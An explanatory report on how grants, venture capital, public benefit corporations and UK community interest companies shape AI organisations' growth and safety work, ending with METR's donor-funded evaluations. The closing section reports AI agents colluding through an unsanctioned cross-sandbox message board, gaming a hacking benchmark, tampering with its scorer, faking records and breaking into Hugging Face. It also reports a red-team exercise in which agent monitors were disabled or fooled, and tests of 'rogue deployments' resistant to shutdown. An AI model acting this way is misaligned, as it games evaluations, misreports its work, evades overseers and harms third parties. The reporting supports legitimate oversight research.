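# How grants, community ownership and venture capital affect the growth and safety work of AI organisations

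## How AI organisations are financed and what investors expect

Some organisations that build or study artificial intelligence (AI) rely on grants from foundations or governments, some spend what they earn from selling a product, and others sell shares to investors who hope for very large returns. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, have both raised billions of dollars from investors in this way. Each source of money brings its own obligations, which can affect how fast an organisation grows, whether it can work slowly, and how much safety-oriented innovation it does. Safety-oriented innovation means research and products whose main aim is to make AI less likely to cause harm, such as evaluation (testing a model for dangerous abilities), interpretability (studying how a model works inside) and safeguards against misuse.

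An organisation's capital structure describes who has put money in, what the organisation owes them, and what they control. Critics argue that a capital structure built around venture capital leaves too little room for safety work. Whether they are right depends partly on company law and partly on financial arithmetic.

### Grants, revenue, debt and shares

| Source of money | What the organisation owes | What control the provider gains | What the provider gains if the organisation becomes hugely valuable |
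|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | The agreed work, and usually a report on it | No vote, but the funder can decline to renew | Nothing financial |
| Revenue | The product or service | No vote, but a large customer can leave | Nothing directly |
| Debt | Fixed repayments with interest | Whatever the loan terms allow | Interest only, unless the loan carries a right to shares |
| Shares | No fixed repayment, but a part of any profits paid out and of the price in a sale | Votes, and often board seats and vetoes | A proportionate part of the whole gain |

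The boundaries between types of funding are less sharp in practice. A nonprofit with one large funder may depend on next year's grant as heavily as a startup depends on its investors, even though the funder has no vote. Lenders to startups often want more than interest because so many of their borrowers fail. According to the legal scholar Weiss in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, even plain loans to startups often come with a warrant, a right to buy shares later.

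Lenders can also gain control of a company, even one with a public purpose written into its charter. In early 2025 MPower Financing, a student loan company with such a charter, ran short of cash and risked falling below the minimum cash balance required by a loan. Two of its existing lenders offered new financing. A committee of independent directors looked for other offers and then accepted this one, which allowed the lenders to raise their combined ownership from about 25% to nearly 85% (Greco and Guarnera, 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*).

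### Nonprofits, ordinary companies and public benefit corporations

A nonprofit may earn a surplus but may not pay it out to owners. It has no shares to sell, so it relies on grants, donations and revenue. Donors to many US nonprofits can deduct their gifts from tax. *Building The CI Corporation*, the Collective Intelligence Project's brief on alternatives to venture finance, calls this a large benefit to private donors. State attorneys general oversee nonprofits, but Weiss cites legal research that finds this oversight often weak, with few resources and infrequent action. British law offers a form between a nonprofit and an ordinary company, the community interest company, which can sell shares but has locked assets and capped dividends.

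Most US startups are ordinary companies under the law of Delaware, a state with a specialised business court. Their directors must try to maximise the company's long-term value for shareholders, and may consider employees, customers or the public only as a means to that end. Weiss thinks people overstate how strictly this duty limits safety spending. Directors can defend most safety measures as good for long-term value, judges rarely second-guess them, and investors in Silicon Valley seldom sue because a reputation for suing founders would lose them future deals.

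A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors have a wider duty. It can sell shares, pay dividends and list on a stock exchange like any other company. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, its directors must balance:

- the financial interests of shareholders,
- the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and
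- the specific public benefit that the company has named in its charter.

The law does not weight or rank the three interests, and the public cannot enforce the balance between them. Directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit, and only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue. In a listed company, the threshold is 2% or $2m worth of shares, whichever is less. Shareholders in a private PBC worth $100bn would therefore need $2bn of shares to sue, but only $2m after a listing. A PBC must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit. It does not have to publish the report or have an outsider check it unless its charter or bylaws require that.

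Delaware created the PBC in 2013, but no court ruled on what PBC directors must do until the MPower decision of 29 July 2026. Shareholders had sued over the financing, relying on a 1986 rule that directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best price reasonably available. The judge dismissed the claims, holding that PBC directors have no such duty because they must weigh all three interests. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco) interprets the decision as significant protection for any PBC board that informs itself, has no conflict of interest and acts for a rational purpose.

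That protection covers directors who delay a product for safety reasons, and it would also seem to cover those who weigh the same risks and release it early. The shareholders in the MPower case challenged only the search for a better price, not the balancing as a whole, so the ruling gives little idea of what a failure to balance would look like.

Shareholders can also vote to end a company's PBC status by amending its charter. Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* subchapter, the board must first propose the amendment, and holders of a majority of the outstanding voting shares must then approve it. *Delaware Corporate Law Amendments Address Emergency Powers, Public Benefit Corporations* (Micheletti, 2020) reports that Delaware cut the approval threshold in 2020 from two thirds to a simple majority, both for companies becoming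 PBCs and for PBCs reverting to ordinary companies. A charter can require a larger majority, and removing that requirement takes the same larger majority.

Shareholders cannot start the process themselves because the board must act first, according to the legal textbook site Open Casebook. In most companies this is a modest obstacle, since shareholders elect the board and a determined majority can replace the directors and then vote for the change. The obstacle is greater where someone else picks the directors. OpenAI has tried a version of this with a nonprofit parent, and Anthropic with a trust. The parent and the trust are both mission guardians, meaning people or bodies with no financial stake who can override investors to protect the company's stated purpose.

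PBCs are still rare among startups. Weiss cites a count of 707 investments in Delaware PBCs between 2013 and 2019, when venture investors made about 50,000 investments in all. He attributes much of this rarity to legal uncertainty, which the 2026 ruling has partly resolved.

### How a venture fund works

Venture capital is money pooled in fixed-term funds that buy shares in young companies. Investors expect a few very large gains to make up for many losses. A fund's managers first collect promises of money from outside investors, such as pension funds, university endowments and wealthy families, and add a little of their own. The median venture manager commits 1.7% of the fund, according to Carta's *Fund Economics Report 2025* (2025), which draws on some 2,000 private funds.

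US venture funds commonly last at least ten years, according to Chambers' legal guide *Venture Capital 2025* (2025). Managers call in most of the promised money during the first three to five years, buy shares with it, and keep some back for later investments in the companies that do well. They then wait for each company to reach an exit, usually a sale or a stock market listing, which lets investors turn their shares into cash. From 2011 to 2023, the average time from a US startup's first venture investment to its exit was roughly five to six years for sales and five to eight for listings, according to figures cited by Weiss. A company that takes money in year four of a ten-year fund has about six years to reach an exit before the fund is due to close, though managers can often extend a fund somewhat.

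Fund managers charge an annual fee and keep a share of the fund's profits, almost always 20%. Chambers puts the fee at 1–3% in most funds, and Carta finds a median of 2% during the investment period. In a $100m fund, the typical manager would have $1.7m of their own money at risk and would earn $50m from a profit of $250m.

That profit is roughly what a successful fund of this size has to make. Suppose the managers of a $100m fund aim to return three times their investors' money, or $300m. The investors first get back their $100m and then receive 80% of everything above it. If P is the total that the fund collects from all its exits, then:

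100 + 0.8 × (P − 100) = 300, so P = 350.

The fund must collect $350m. If it owns 15% of a company at exit, that company would have to be worth about $2.3bn ($350m ÷ 0.15) to supply the whole amount. The same stake in a sound firm worth $30m would supply $4.5m, or about 1% of what the fund needs.

A venture fund can lose money even if every company it backs becomes a sound business. Fees might take up to $20m of a $100m fund over its life, leaving $80m to invest. Suppose the managers put $4m into each of twenty companies and own 15% of each at exit. If all twenty became solid businesses worth $30m each, the fund would collect $90m, which is less than the $100m its investors put in.

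Returns are usually much more uneven. Most of a fund's companies fail or do little more than return the money, and one or two produce nearly all the gains, a pattern that investors call a power law. If ten of the same twenty companies return nothing, six return their $4m and three return $12m each, the fund receives $60m from those nineteen. The remaining $290m has to come from the twentieth company, which must be worth about $1.9bn. Managers cannot know which company that will be, so they have reason to want every company they back to aim for that size.

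Investors also have reason to want their returns soon, because a delay lowers the annual rate. Investors who triple their money in seven years earn about 17% a year, while those who triple it in nine years earn about 13%. A company that pauses for a year of safety research could therefore reach the same value a year later and still be a worse investment.

The type of share that venture investors buy strengthens the preference for a very large outcome. They normally hold convertible preferred shares. When someone buys the company, the holder can take back a fixed sum, usually the amount it originally paid, before founders and employees receive anything. Alternatively, it can convert to common shares and take its percentage of the price. Here is what a fund that paid $4m for its 15% would receive, leaving other investors aside:

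| Sale price of the company | The fund's choice | The fund receives | Founders and employees receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | Fixed sum | $4m | $6m |
| $30m | Convert | $4.5m | $25.5m |
| $2.33bn | Convert | $350m | $1.98bn |

A sale at $30m instead of $10m is worth an extra $19.5m to the founders and employees, but only $0.5m to the fund. Suppose the company could give up the $30m sale for a one in 200 chance of reaching $2.33bn, with a sale at $10m otherwise. The company's expected value would fall from $30m to about $21.6m, while the fund's expected receipts would rise from $4.5m to about $5.7m. A fund that cared only about its own receipts would favour the gamble, and founders who reasoned the same way would refuse it. Real investors also care about their reputation with founders, and real odds are never so clear, but the terms of the shares create this conflict even when nobody is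 greedy or careless.

### How the need for a large exit reaches research decisions

Investors' expectations can affect what researchers work on, even though investors do not run research teams. This influence comes through formal control, the company's dependence on its next round of funding, and the shares that employees own.

Investors gain more formal control with each funding round. The investor who leads a major round usually gets a board seat. Founders tend to control the board at the start, then share it equally with investors, and may later be in the minority. Investors can usually veto major decisions well before they have a majority. Founders whom many investors want to back have more bargaining power and can keep more control. A board's decision to approve a budget, set a sales target, replace the chief executive or accept an offer for the company may determine whether an interpretability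 project continues, even though the board is unlikely to vote on the project itself.

Venture investors provide money in stages, and the company returns for more every year or two. Their leverage grows as its cash runs down. The company can look for money elsewhere, but outsiders will wonder why the investors who know it best have declined to invest again. An existing investor can therefore make the next payment conditional on a change of strategy, such as releasing a product before it is ready.

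Weiss argues that informal leverage can outweigh formal control, even when a mission guardian holds every vote. His example is a startup with one product, whose controller cares only about the good of society. The product's net value to society is V without a safety feature and V + 10 with it, while closing the company has a value of 0. The feature would make the product somewhat less profitable. The company is nearly out of cash, and its only investor threatens to let it close unless it releases the product immediately, without the feature.

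| Value without the feature (V) | Value with the feature | What the controller does if free | What the controller does under threat | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | Releases nothing (0) | Lets the company close (0) | 0 |
| −5 | 5 | Adds the feature and releases (5) | Lets the company close (0) | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | Adds the feature and releases (15) | Releases without the feature (5) | 10 |

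In the last row the controller gives in, which is right by its own standard because a product worth 5 is better than no product. In general, the threat causes society no loss when V is below −10, a loss of 10 when V is above 0, and a loss between 0 and 10 for values in between. The threat does the most damage to products that are already good on balance. Only a controller who refused every compromise on safety would be immune to it, but that controller would also reject useful products.

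The numbers are invented, and the example rests on two strong assumptions. The company must have no other source of money, and the threat must be believable even though an investor who carried it out would lose most of its own stake. The power law makes the second assumption more plausible, because a fund with nineteen other companies may well prefer to spend its reserves on one of them. A company with several eager funders, or with enough revenue to cover its costs, could ignore the threat.

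Large technology companies, star founders and staff can also have this kind of leverage over AI startups. Technology companies supply computing power and data as well as cash, and may want early access to the technology or more sales of their own cloud services. A star founder or the staff can threaten to leave, and employees' shares can affect whether staff do so.

Startups generally pay below-market salaries and make up the difference with shares. An engineer who owns 0.1% of a company has a stake worth about $30,000 if the company is worth $30m, and about $2.3m if it is worth $2.3bn. Even without pressure from investors, that engineer has a personal reason to prefer work that raises the company's value and to object when the board puts that value at risk. Researchers may also join a company because they believe in its safety work, and some will give up money for it, so how strongly shares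 influence them has to be assessed case by case.

Weiss's main example of informal power is OpenAI in November 2023. The board of its nonprofit parent had full legal control and used it to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Almost all employees threatened to quit. Microsoft, the largest investor, announced that it would hire Altman, and other investors considered writing their holdings down to zero. Altman was back in five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats. The episode shows that legal control may fail when a board uses it. It is weaker evidence about safety research, because the dispute was over the company's leadership and several kinds of leverage worked at once.

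Weiss's case is mostly theoretical, and he does not claim to have shown that these structures failed at OpenAI or Anthropic. He writes that two companies are too few for that. In a shorter piece for ECGI, a corporate governance institute, he suggests that such structures may advertise a commitment to safety better than they enforce it. He advises asking which backer's departure would hurt a company most.

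### The crowding-out claim

Crowding out happens when work that promises investors a higher return displaces safety or public-benefit work. Unlike mission drift, which is an organisation's gradual move away from its founding purpose, crowding out can happen from the start, when investors decide which organisations to fund.

The Collective Intelligence Project argues that venture capital favours software businesses that own few assets, grow fast and pay off soon, and neglects science, hardware, infrastructure and public goods. In its view, this matters because investors put $612bn into venture deals worldwide in 2021, and because governments and philanthropies have begun to copy the approach. If they have, grants may come with some of the same expectations.

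Part of this description fits poorly with the companies that train the largest AI models. They need enormous amounts of computing hardware, and investors have funded them anyway, so venture capital will pay for expensive, risky science when the possible exit is large enough. The description fits much better with a small group that tests other companies' models or builds a public tool for doing so, because such a group may do valuable work and have no route to a $2bn valuation.

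Put precisely, the claim is that an AI organisation with venture funding does less safety-oriented innovation than the same organisation would do with money that carried lower expectations. It holds only if all of these premises do:

1. The investors need an outcome so large that a sound but modest organisation is almost no use to them. The arithmetic bears this out for a conventional venture fund. It does not apply to lenders or to most grant-makers, and it may not apply to a technology company that invests in order to sell more computing power.

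2. Safety work makes that outcome less likely, or delays it. This is plausible when safety work takes researchers and computing time away from products, or holds up a release. It is false when customers pay for safety, or when safety work prevents a scandal or lawsuit that would have wrecked the company's value. Weiss points out that owners who can gain without limit from a company's future have a reason to support work of this second kind.

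3. The investors' need actually reaches the people who set research priorities. Good evidence would be a decision that changed after an investor objected, or after cash ran low. A company that kept its safety plans while investors competed to fund it would count against the premise, and so would one whose founders cut those plans when no investor had any hold over them.

4. With other money, the same organisation would have done more. This is the hardest premise to test, since nobody can observe the same organisation with a different set of funders. Competition from rival firms might have forced the same choices on a nonprofit. Managers might also have misjudged a risk, which Weiss treats as a separate problem from conflict of interest and one that disinterested directors may handle worse than insiders do, because they know less about the product. And without venture money the organisation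 might have stayed tiny or never existed.

The effect of a funding model on safety work can also depend on the measure. A company that raises $1bn and spends 5% of it on safety has a safety budget of $50m, five times that of a nonprofit that spends its entire $10m on safety. The nonprofit devotes a far larger share of its money to the work. If the company would have spent $100m on safety under more patient owners, then investor pressure has crowded out half of that spending, even though the company still spends more than the nonprofit.

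## Community interest companies

A community interest company (CIC) is a British limited company that exists mainly to benefit a community rather than enrich its owners. It can trade, borrow, employ people and pay its directors like any other company, and some CICs can sell shares. But the law limits what shareholders can take out, so a CIC cannot offer the very large returns that a venture fund needs. If the crowding-out claim is right, an AI organisation in this form should be freer to work slowly and put safety first. It should also find it harder to raise money.

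### Purpose, assets and oversight

Parliament created the community interest company (CIC) in the *Companies (Audit, Investigations and Community Enterprise) Act 2004*, and the first CICs registered in 2005. Section 30 of the Act forbids CICs to distribute assets to their members unless regulations allow it.

To register, a company must pass the community interest test. According to the CIC Regulator's *Community Interest Companies Guidance*, last updated in April 2025, it must show that a reasonable person might think its activities benefit the community. The community can be the whole population or a group with something in common, in Britain or abroad, but not the founder's friends or one employer's staff. A company that tests AI models for the public's benefit could plausibly pass. A group that campaigns for AI laws might fail, because the rules exclude a wide range of political activity.

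The company must keep meeting the community interest test for as long as it exists. Each year its directors file a public report with the company's accounts, covering what it did for the community, how it consulted the people affected and what it paid its directors. A Delaware public benefit corporation, by contrast, can keep its report private.

The asset lock is the strictest part of the form. Once a CIC has paid its debts, its assets can leave it only in one of these ways:

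- at full market value, so that the CIC receives as much as it gives up,
- to another asset-locked body, such as a charity or another CIC, that its articles name or the Regulator approves,
- in some other way that benefits the community.

If a CIC closes, shareholders get back what they paid for their shares and any unpaid dividend, and the remaining assets stay under the asset lock. Members cannot vote to remove the lock. A CIC can dissolve or become a charity, but it cannot become an ordinary company, as a Delaware public benefit corporation can.

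Founders have to choose between two types of CIC at the start, because a company cannot switch later. A CIC limited by guarantee has no shareholders. Its members promise a small sum, often £1, towards its debts if it fails. A CIC limited by shares can pay dividends, either to asset-locked bodies only or to private investors as well. According to the same guidance, grant-makers tend to prefer the guarantee type, so founders who choose shares in order to attract investors may find grants harder to win.

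Charities also have locked assets, but they get better tax treatment. Preston (2026) notes in *We need pumped up CICs regulation, not a watered-down watchdog* that CICs cannot claim Gift Aid, a refund that adds 25p to each pound a UK taxpayer gives to charity. In exchange, CIC founders keep more control. They can sit on the board and draw a salary, while the trustees who run a charity are usually unpaid.

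Oversight of these companies is light. The Regulator of Community Interest Companies' *Annual Report 2024 to 2025* (2025) records 36 complaints and no formal investigations in the year. Preston puts the office's income at £474,000, about 1% of the Charity Commission's government funding, and suspects that few people complain because few know the office exists. The government plans to merge the office into Companies House, the national company register. An office of that size could check whether an AI developer had paid too large a dividend, but it could hardly judge whether the developer had tested its models properly.

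Community interest companies (CICs) are popular. The Regulator counted 37,081 in March 2025, after a year in which a record 8,376 registered and 3,832 dissolved. Those it profiles include a repair workshop, an outdoor swimming network and a project for teenagers in rural Wales.

### What investors can earn

Under current guidance, a CIC can pay private shareholders at most 35% of its profits in dividends. A CIC that raises £1m from shareholders and makes £200,000 a year after tax may pay them up to £70,000 a year, or 7% of their investment, and must keep the other £130,000 for the business or the community.

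After ten years the shareholders would have received £700,000. The CIC may buy back their shares for no more than the £1m they originally paid, so they would end with at most £1.7m, or 1.7 times their money. That assumes the CIC can spare £1m of the £1.3m it would have kept over the decade.

The 7% depends on the size of the profit and is not a legal ceiling. Before October 2014, a second limit capped the yearly dividend on each share at 20% of the price paid for it. The government dropped it because it discouraged investors, according to *New dividend and performance related interest caps now in place* (2014). If the same CIC made £2m a year, its shareholders could now receive £700,000 a year and end the decade with £8m, compared with £3m under the old rule.

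A venture fund could not rely on community interest companies (CICs) for its returns, because most of its gains come from selling shares to buyers who are paying for future profits, often before the company has made any. A CIC shareholder might find a private buyer willing to pay more than the original price, but that buyer would get only the same capped dividends and no claim on the company's growing assets.

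The fund in the earlier example put $4m into its one great success, owned 15% of it and needed $290m back. If that company were a CIC, the fund could receive at most 5.25% of the company's profits (15% of 35%). The CIC would have to make about $5.4bn in profit before the fund closed, while an ordinary company would only need to find a buyer willing to pay about $1.9bn.

Lenders face looser rules. A CIC can pay normal commercial interest on a loan, with no special limit. A cap applies only when the interest depends on how well the CIC performs, and it now stands at 20% a year of the amount outstanding, up from 10% before October 2014. Here is what different providers of £1m could receive from the CIC with £200,000 of yearly profit, if it repaid the shareholders and lenders in full after ten years:

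| Source of the £1m | Most the provider can receive each year | Total after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Nothing | Nothing |
| Shares | £70,000 | £1.7m |
| Ordinary loan at 8% | £80,000 | £1.8m |
| Loan with profit-linked interest at the cap | £200,000 | £3m |

The terms in the last row would use up the whole profit every year, so few CICs could sustain them. But the table shows that a lender can earn more than a shareholder, and the lender gets paid first. Looser limits on dividends may therefore matter less than they seem to. In 2013 the Regulator of Community Interest Companies wrote that changes made in 2010 had not increased take-up and called this disappointing.

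### Grants, loans and public innovation money

Most CICs could not promise investors £70,000 a year anyway. Active Youth NI, which runs exercise sessions for children, told the Regulator that about 70% of its income came from paid services and 30% from grants. The Game Change Project, which works with teenagers in Wales, had expected its local council to pay for its work, but the contracts never came. It survived on donations and on grants from funders such as the National Lottery Community Fund and Comic Relief.

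Paulina Tenner, who founded the grant consultancy GrantTree, recommends three sources of funding to AI safety groups that are limited companies: the public innovation agency Innovate UK, the Catapult technology centres, and tax credits for research. Tenner sells help with such applications and does not mention CICs. But a CIC is a limited company, so its legal form alone should not stop it from applying.

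The government also offers computing power through a fund that, according to Computer Weekly, gives open-source AI projects £500,000 worth, or 160,000 hours on the specialised chips (GPUs) that run AI models. For a small CIC this would work like a grant. The much larger Sovereign AI fund is a less obvious match. It invests directly in startups and offers each up to a million GPU hours, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. If the fund buys shares to profit from a rise in their value, a CIC has little to offer it.

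### CommonAI and the thin evidence on AI

Few AI organisations have been community interest companies for long enough to show what effect the form has. For example, Companies House lists the Responsible AI Network CIC as a software company in Liverpool, incorporated in May 2024, but the entry does not include what the company has built or earned.

CommonAI CIC, in Cambridge, has far more funding. Startups, larger companies and academics join as members, work on shared AI technology, and can then build it into their own products. CommonAI later releases some of the technology to everyone. A sister company, CommonAI Compute Ltd, helps members get affordable GPU time. In *CommonAI* (2026), Mishcon de Reya, the law firm that helped design this structure, describes the CIC as the non-profit at its centre.

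CommonAI launched in September 2025. Five months later, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public body that funds ambitious research, committed £50m to a laboratory that CommonAI would run. The first grant was £16m, according to CommonAI (2026). ARIA's *Scaling Compute* lists another £20m for the laboratory from a government department.

The laboratory builds working racks of AI hardware, each with one unproven component such as a new processor or an optical switch, and runs real models on them. This lets a startup show how its component compares with commercial systems without building the rest of the rack. Partners must match ARIA's support with their own money or technical work.

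Nobody can yet tell from filed accounts how well CommonAI has used the money. Companies House lists a company limited by guarantee, apparently the CIC under an earlier name, whose first accounts run to 31 December 2025, before the ARIA grant began. ARIA has advertised for a laboratory director whose job includes working out the laboratory's long-term funding, so how it will be funded after the £50m is still undecided.

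CommonAI grew quickly without selling shares, but its main project so far aims to make AI cheaper to run, not safer. ARIA's programme director talks of cutting computing costs a thousandfold, which would help careful and careless developers alike. CommonAI's High Assurance programme is closer to safety work, since it covers AI for uses where correctness or safety is critical to a business. It came second, after the programme ARIA chose to fund. The asset lock keeps CommonAI's assets for the community, but a large grant-maker can still decide what the company works on first.

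CommonAI also has ties to venture capital through the investment firm Anthemis, which helped to launch it and intends to raise a series of CommonAI-branded venture funds (Anthemis, 2025). These funds would buy shares in startups that use the platform, not in the CIC. Investors could therefore profit from technology that a non-profit helped to develop, while the startups they back would face the usual pressure for an exit. Once the funds exist, that pressure may also affect which projects the CIC takes on.

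### Slow development or small organisations

One argument for doing slow, careful work in a CIC is that shareholders can never sell at a large profit, so they have little reason to push for a rushed release. A year's delay costs them at most a year of modest dividends. Staff also have no shares that might make them rich, so they have less personal reason to object when the directors choose caution.

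lowRISC, another Cambridge CIC, offers the best evidence, although it designs computer chips and not AI. lowRISC describes its aim as getting the foundations right without cutting corners. It incorporated in 2014 and worked with a coalition that included Google on OpenTitan, an open-source security chip whose design anyone can inspect. The University of Cambridge credits five years of collaboration and investment by coalition members for the result, which it calls the first commercial-quality open-source chip. According to Mishcon de Reya, the chip now ships in Chromebook laptops.

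lowRISC is also small. Eleven years after its founding, the company-data site Endole listed 22 employees and total assets of £5.6m. And it could take its time partly because large companies were willing to keep paying. An ordinary company with the same patient backers might have worked just as carefully.

The objection that a CIC mostly means staying small rests partly on arithmetic. If the CIC in the earlier example, with £1m of capital and £200,000 of profit, pays the maximum dividend, reinvests the rest and earns the same return on each new pound, its profit grows by 13% a year and slightly more than triples in ten years. That growth is respectable for most businesses but far too slow for one that must buy a large computing cluster next year. A CIC also cannot make up for low salaries with shares that might rise sharply in value, as startups do, so it must pay skilled AI researchers in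 cash or find people who will accept less.

The average CIC is a poor guide to how large the form allows an organisation to grow. Someone who wants to run a local swimming group has no use for venture money, and the group would probably stay small as an ordinary company too. CommonAI's £50m shows that a CIC can become large quickly when a public funder wants what it makes.

About one in ten CICs dissolved in 2024–25, and the Regulator reports that 22% of those incorporated in 2005 still exist. Without a matched group of ordinary companies, these figures cannot show whether being a CIC makes failure more likely, but they do show that a CIC can run out of money like any other company. For an AI safety group, becoming a CIC removes investors' reason to hurry, but the group still needs a customer, lender or grant-maker who will pay for slow work.

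### Not-for-profit ownership of large AI developers

Some economists want to change who owns the biggest AI developers. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that competition, profit and speed pull AI development away from safety. They suggest turning the core laboratories into not-for-profit bodies with a social purpose and collective ownership. Alternatively, they suggest nationalising AI development or giving it to an international research institution modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

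O'Neill and colleagues cite research suggesting that not-for-profit and democratically owned businesses meet people's real needs better than shareholder-owned corporations do. It is much less certain that this would hold for an AI laboratory racing to obtain computing power. They favour worker cooperatives more broadly, but recognise that AI affects all of humanity and not just the staff of a few companies. Staff who share in a cooperative's profits may also want a fast release, for the same reasons as staff who own shares. A CIC partly avoids this problem because it cannot exist only for its employees' benefit.

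In principle, a large AI developer could become a CIC. Its community could be the whole population, and ordinary companies can convert, as 3,163 have done since 2005, including 120 in 2024–25. But shareholders in a successful developer would have to give up nearly all the gain on their shares, so they would refuse unless someone compensated them or a law forced them. O'Neill and colleagues propose that a large AI developer become a CIC, but they do not estimate the compensation or say who would pay it.

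A new AI developer set up as a CIC would struggle to raise enough money. Developers of the largest models need billions, which OpenAI and Anthropic have raised from investors. To pay shareholders 7% a year on £10bn, or £700m, a CIC would need £2bn of annual profit from the start, because it can pay out only 35% of its profits as dividends. A young AI company is more likely to lose money for years while it pays for computing power and staff. Investors in an ordinary company accept those losses because their shares may rise in value, but a CIC cannot offer them that gain. Borrowing would not solve the problem, since £10bn at 8% costs £800m a year in interest whether or not the company makes a profit.

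A developer that was already very profitable could fund itself more easily, because a CIC must keep at least 65% of its profits if its shareholders are private investors, and it can borrow against steady income. Other developers would need grants, almost certainly from governments. ARIA's £50m would cover 0.5% of £10bn. At that scale, governments' willingness to pay matters more than the CIC form. The nationalised laboratory and the AI version of CERN would also depend on that willingness.

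## METR and grant-funded safety research

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a US nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models and studies whether their developers could lose control of them. It is funded almost entirely by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses. As a nonprofit, it has no investors waiting to sell their stakes. Testing a model also costs far less than training one, so donors can plausibly cover the full cost.

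### Income, donors and staff

Beth Barnes founded METR in 2022, according to Wikipedia's *METR*. It was then called ARC Evals and was part of the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit. It became a separate organisation in December 2023, according to METR's *Updates*.

In 2024 METR received $13.6m and spent $8.2m, according to the tax data in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. Donations made up 99.7% of its income and investments the rest. About half of the spending went on salaries. METR ended the year with net assets of $5.4m, enough for about eight months of spending at the 2024 rate.

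METR's first large institutional grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation. The project raised $38m for AI testing, including about $17m for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). The $17m alone would have covered two years of METR's spending at the 2024 rate.

METR now lists other donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the British government's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. METR also earns a little from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

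METR has three rules or habits that bear on its independence:

- It has never accepted money from AI companies.
- It does accept free tokens from them. Tokens are the units in which AI companies sell the use of their models, and METR uses large numbers of them for research and engineering as well as for tests.
- It refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, meaning those that build the most advanced models, and donations made at those employees' direction.

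METR's rule on gifts from AI company employees used to be looser. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* on the Effective Altruism Forum, METR's founder wrote that it would take gifts from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and the gifts stayed below half of its funding. She also wrote that fundraising was the main limit on METR's growth because it restricted recruitment. To judge a company's safety arguments, METR needs people who could otherwise work at that company, and pay at these companies was rising fast.

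METR has since narrowed part of the pay gap. Its *Careers* page advertises base salaries competitive with those at top AI companies, but METR cannot offer shares. Nobody listed in its 2024 tax filing received more than $275,000, including pay from a related organisation.

Donors have nonetheless let METR grow. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, credits them with helping it to hire researchers from leading PhD programmes, turn contractors into full-time staff and recruit an experienced chief operating officer. By September 2026 METR had about 35 employees, compared with thousands at Anthropic. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, takes the METR figure from METR's statements to the press.

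### Work that no customer would buy

Donors don't need a financial return, so they can fund work that could never produce one. METR's *Why donate?* page gives the example of a randomised trial which found that experienced software developers consistently overestimate how much AI tools help them. A company that sells those tools would have had little reason to commission the trial. Another METR study found that the length of tasks AI agents could complete had doubled about every seven months for six years. Forecasters use this result widely, and METR doesn't charge for it.

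METR's most ambitious project for its donors was a joint assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. All four companies let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited written reasoning. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one, but could not make it robust against a determined effort to shut it down.

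One METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic, acting as a misbehaving model. With modest effort, the researcher disabled or fooled the software that monitors Anthropic's agents. But according to METR's progress report, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also read the researcher's notes, as they read a model's reasoning. METR therefore thinks current models would find the same attack very hard.

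Customers might pay for some of this work, and a few safety groups have become companies that sell similar tests. But a customer who pays for a test may want to decide who sees the result. Donors who want the public to know about AI risks would, at least in principle, want the result published.

### The investigation of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to study what the agents had done and why. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what the two nonprofits found.

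The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent attacks a program to obtain a secret code, or "flag". On 8 July one agent decided it could not solve its exercise legitimately. It set up a message board in a storage system that the agents shared, although they were supposed to be working in separate sandboxes. Within four hours the agents had found a way to generate the flags without doing the exercises.

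The agents then wrongly expected the automatic scorer to fail any agent that had obviously cheated. Over several days they tried to make the cheating look legitimate by swapping the programs they had to attack, tampering with the scorer and faking parts of their own records. More than 7% of the transcripts the investigators read contained false outputs, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. Most of these were tests that were easy to spot. About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the scorer worked.

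The investigators also found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, as opposed to the scorer. Independence matters most for a finding like this, which would benefit OpenAI. If OpenAI alone had reported it, the public would have had good reason to doubt it, and more reason than if the company had reported something damaging.

OpenAI set tight limits on the investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards since May and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July. Greenblatt says the agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in and the company's plans to prevent another.

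Three people carried out the investigation on OpenAI's premises over a total of six days, according to the opening of the report as reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had planned for two days but invited them back twice because the first data was too limited. They could not question the internal model behind most of the activity, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers.

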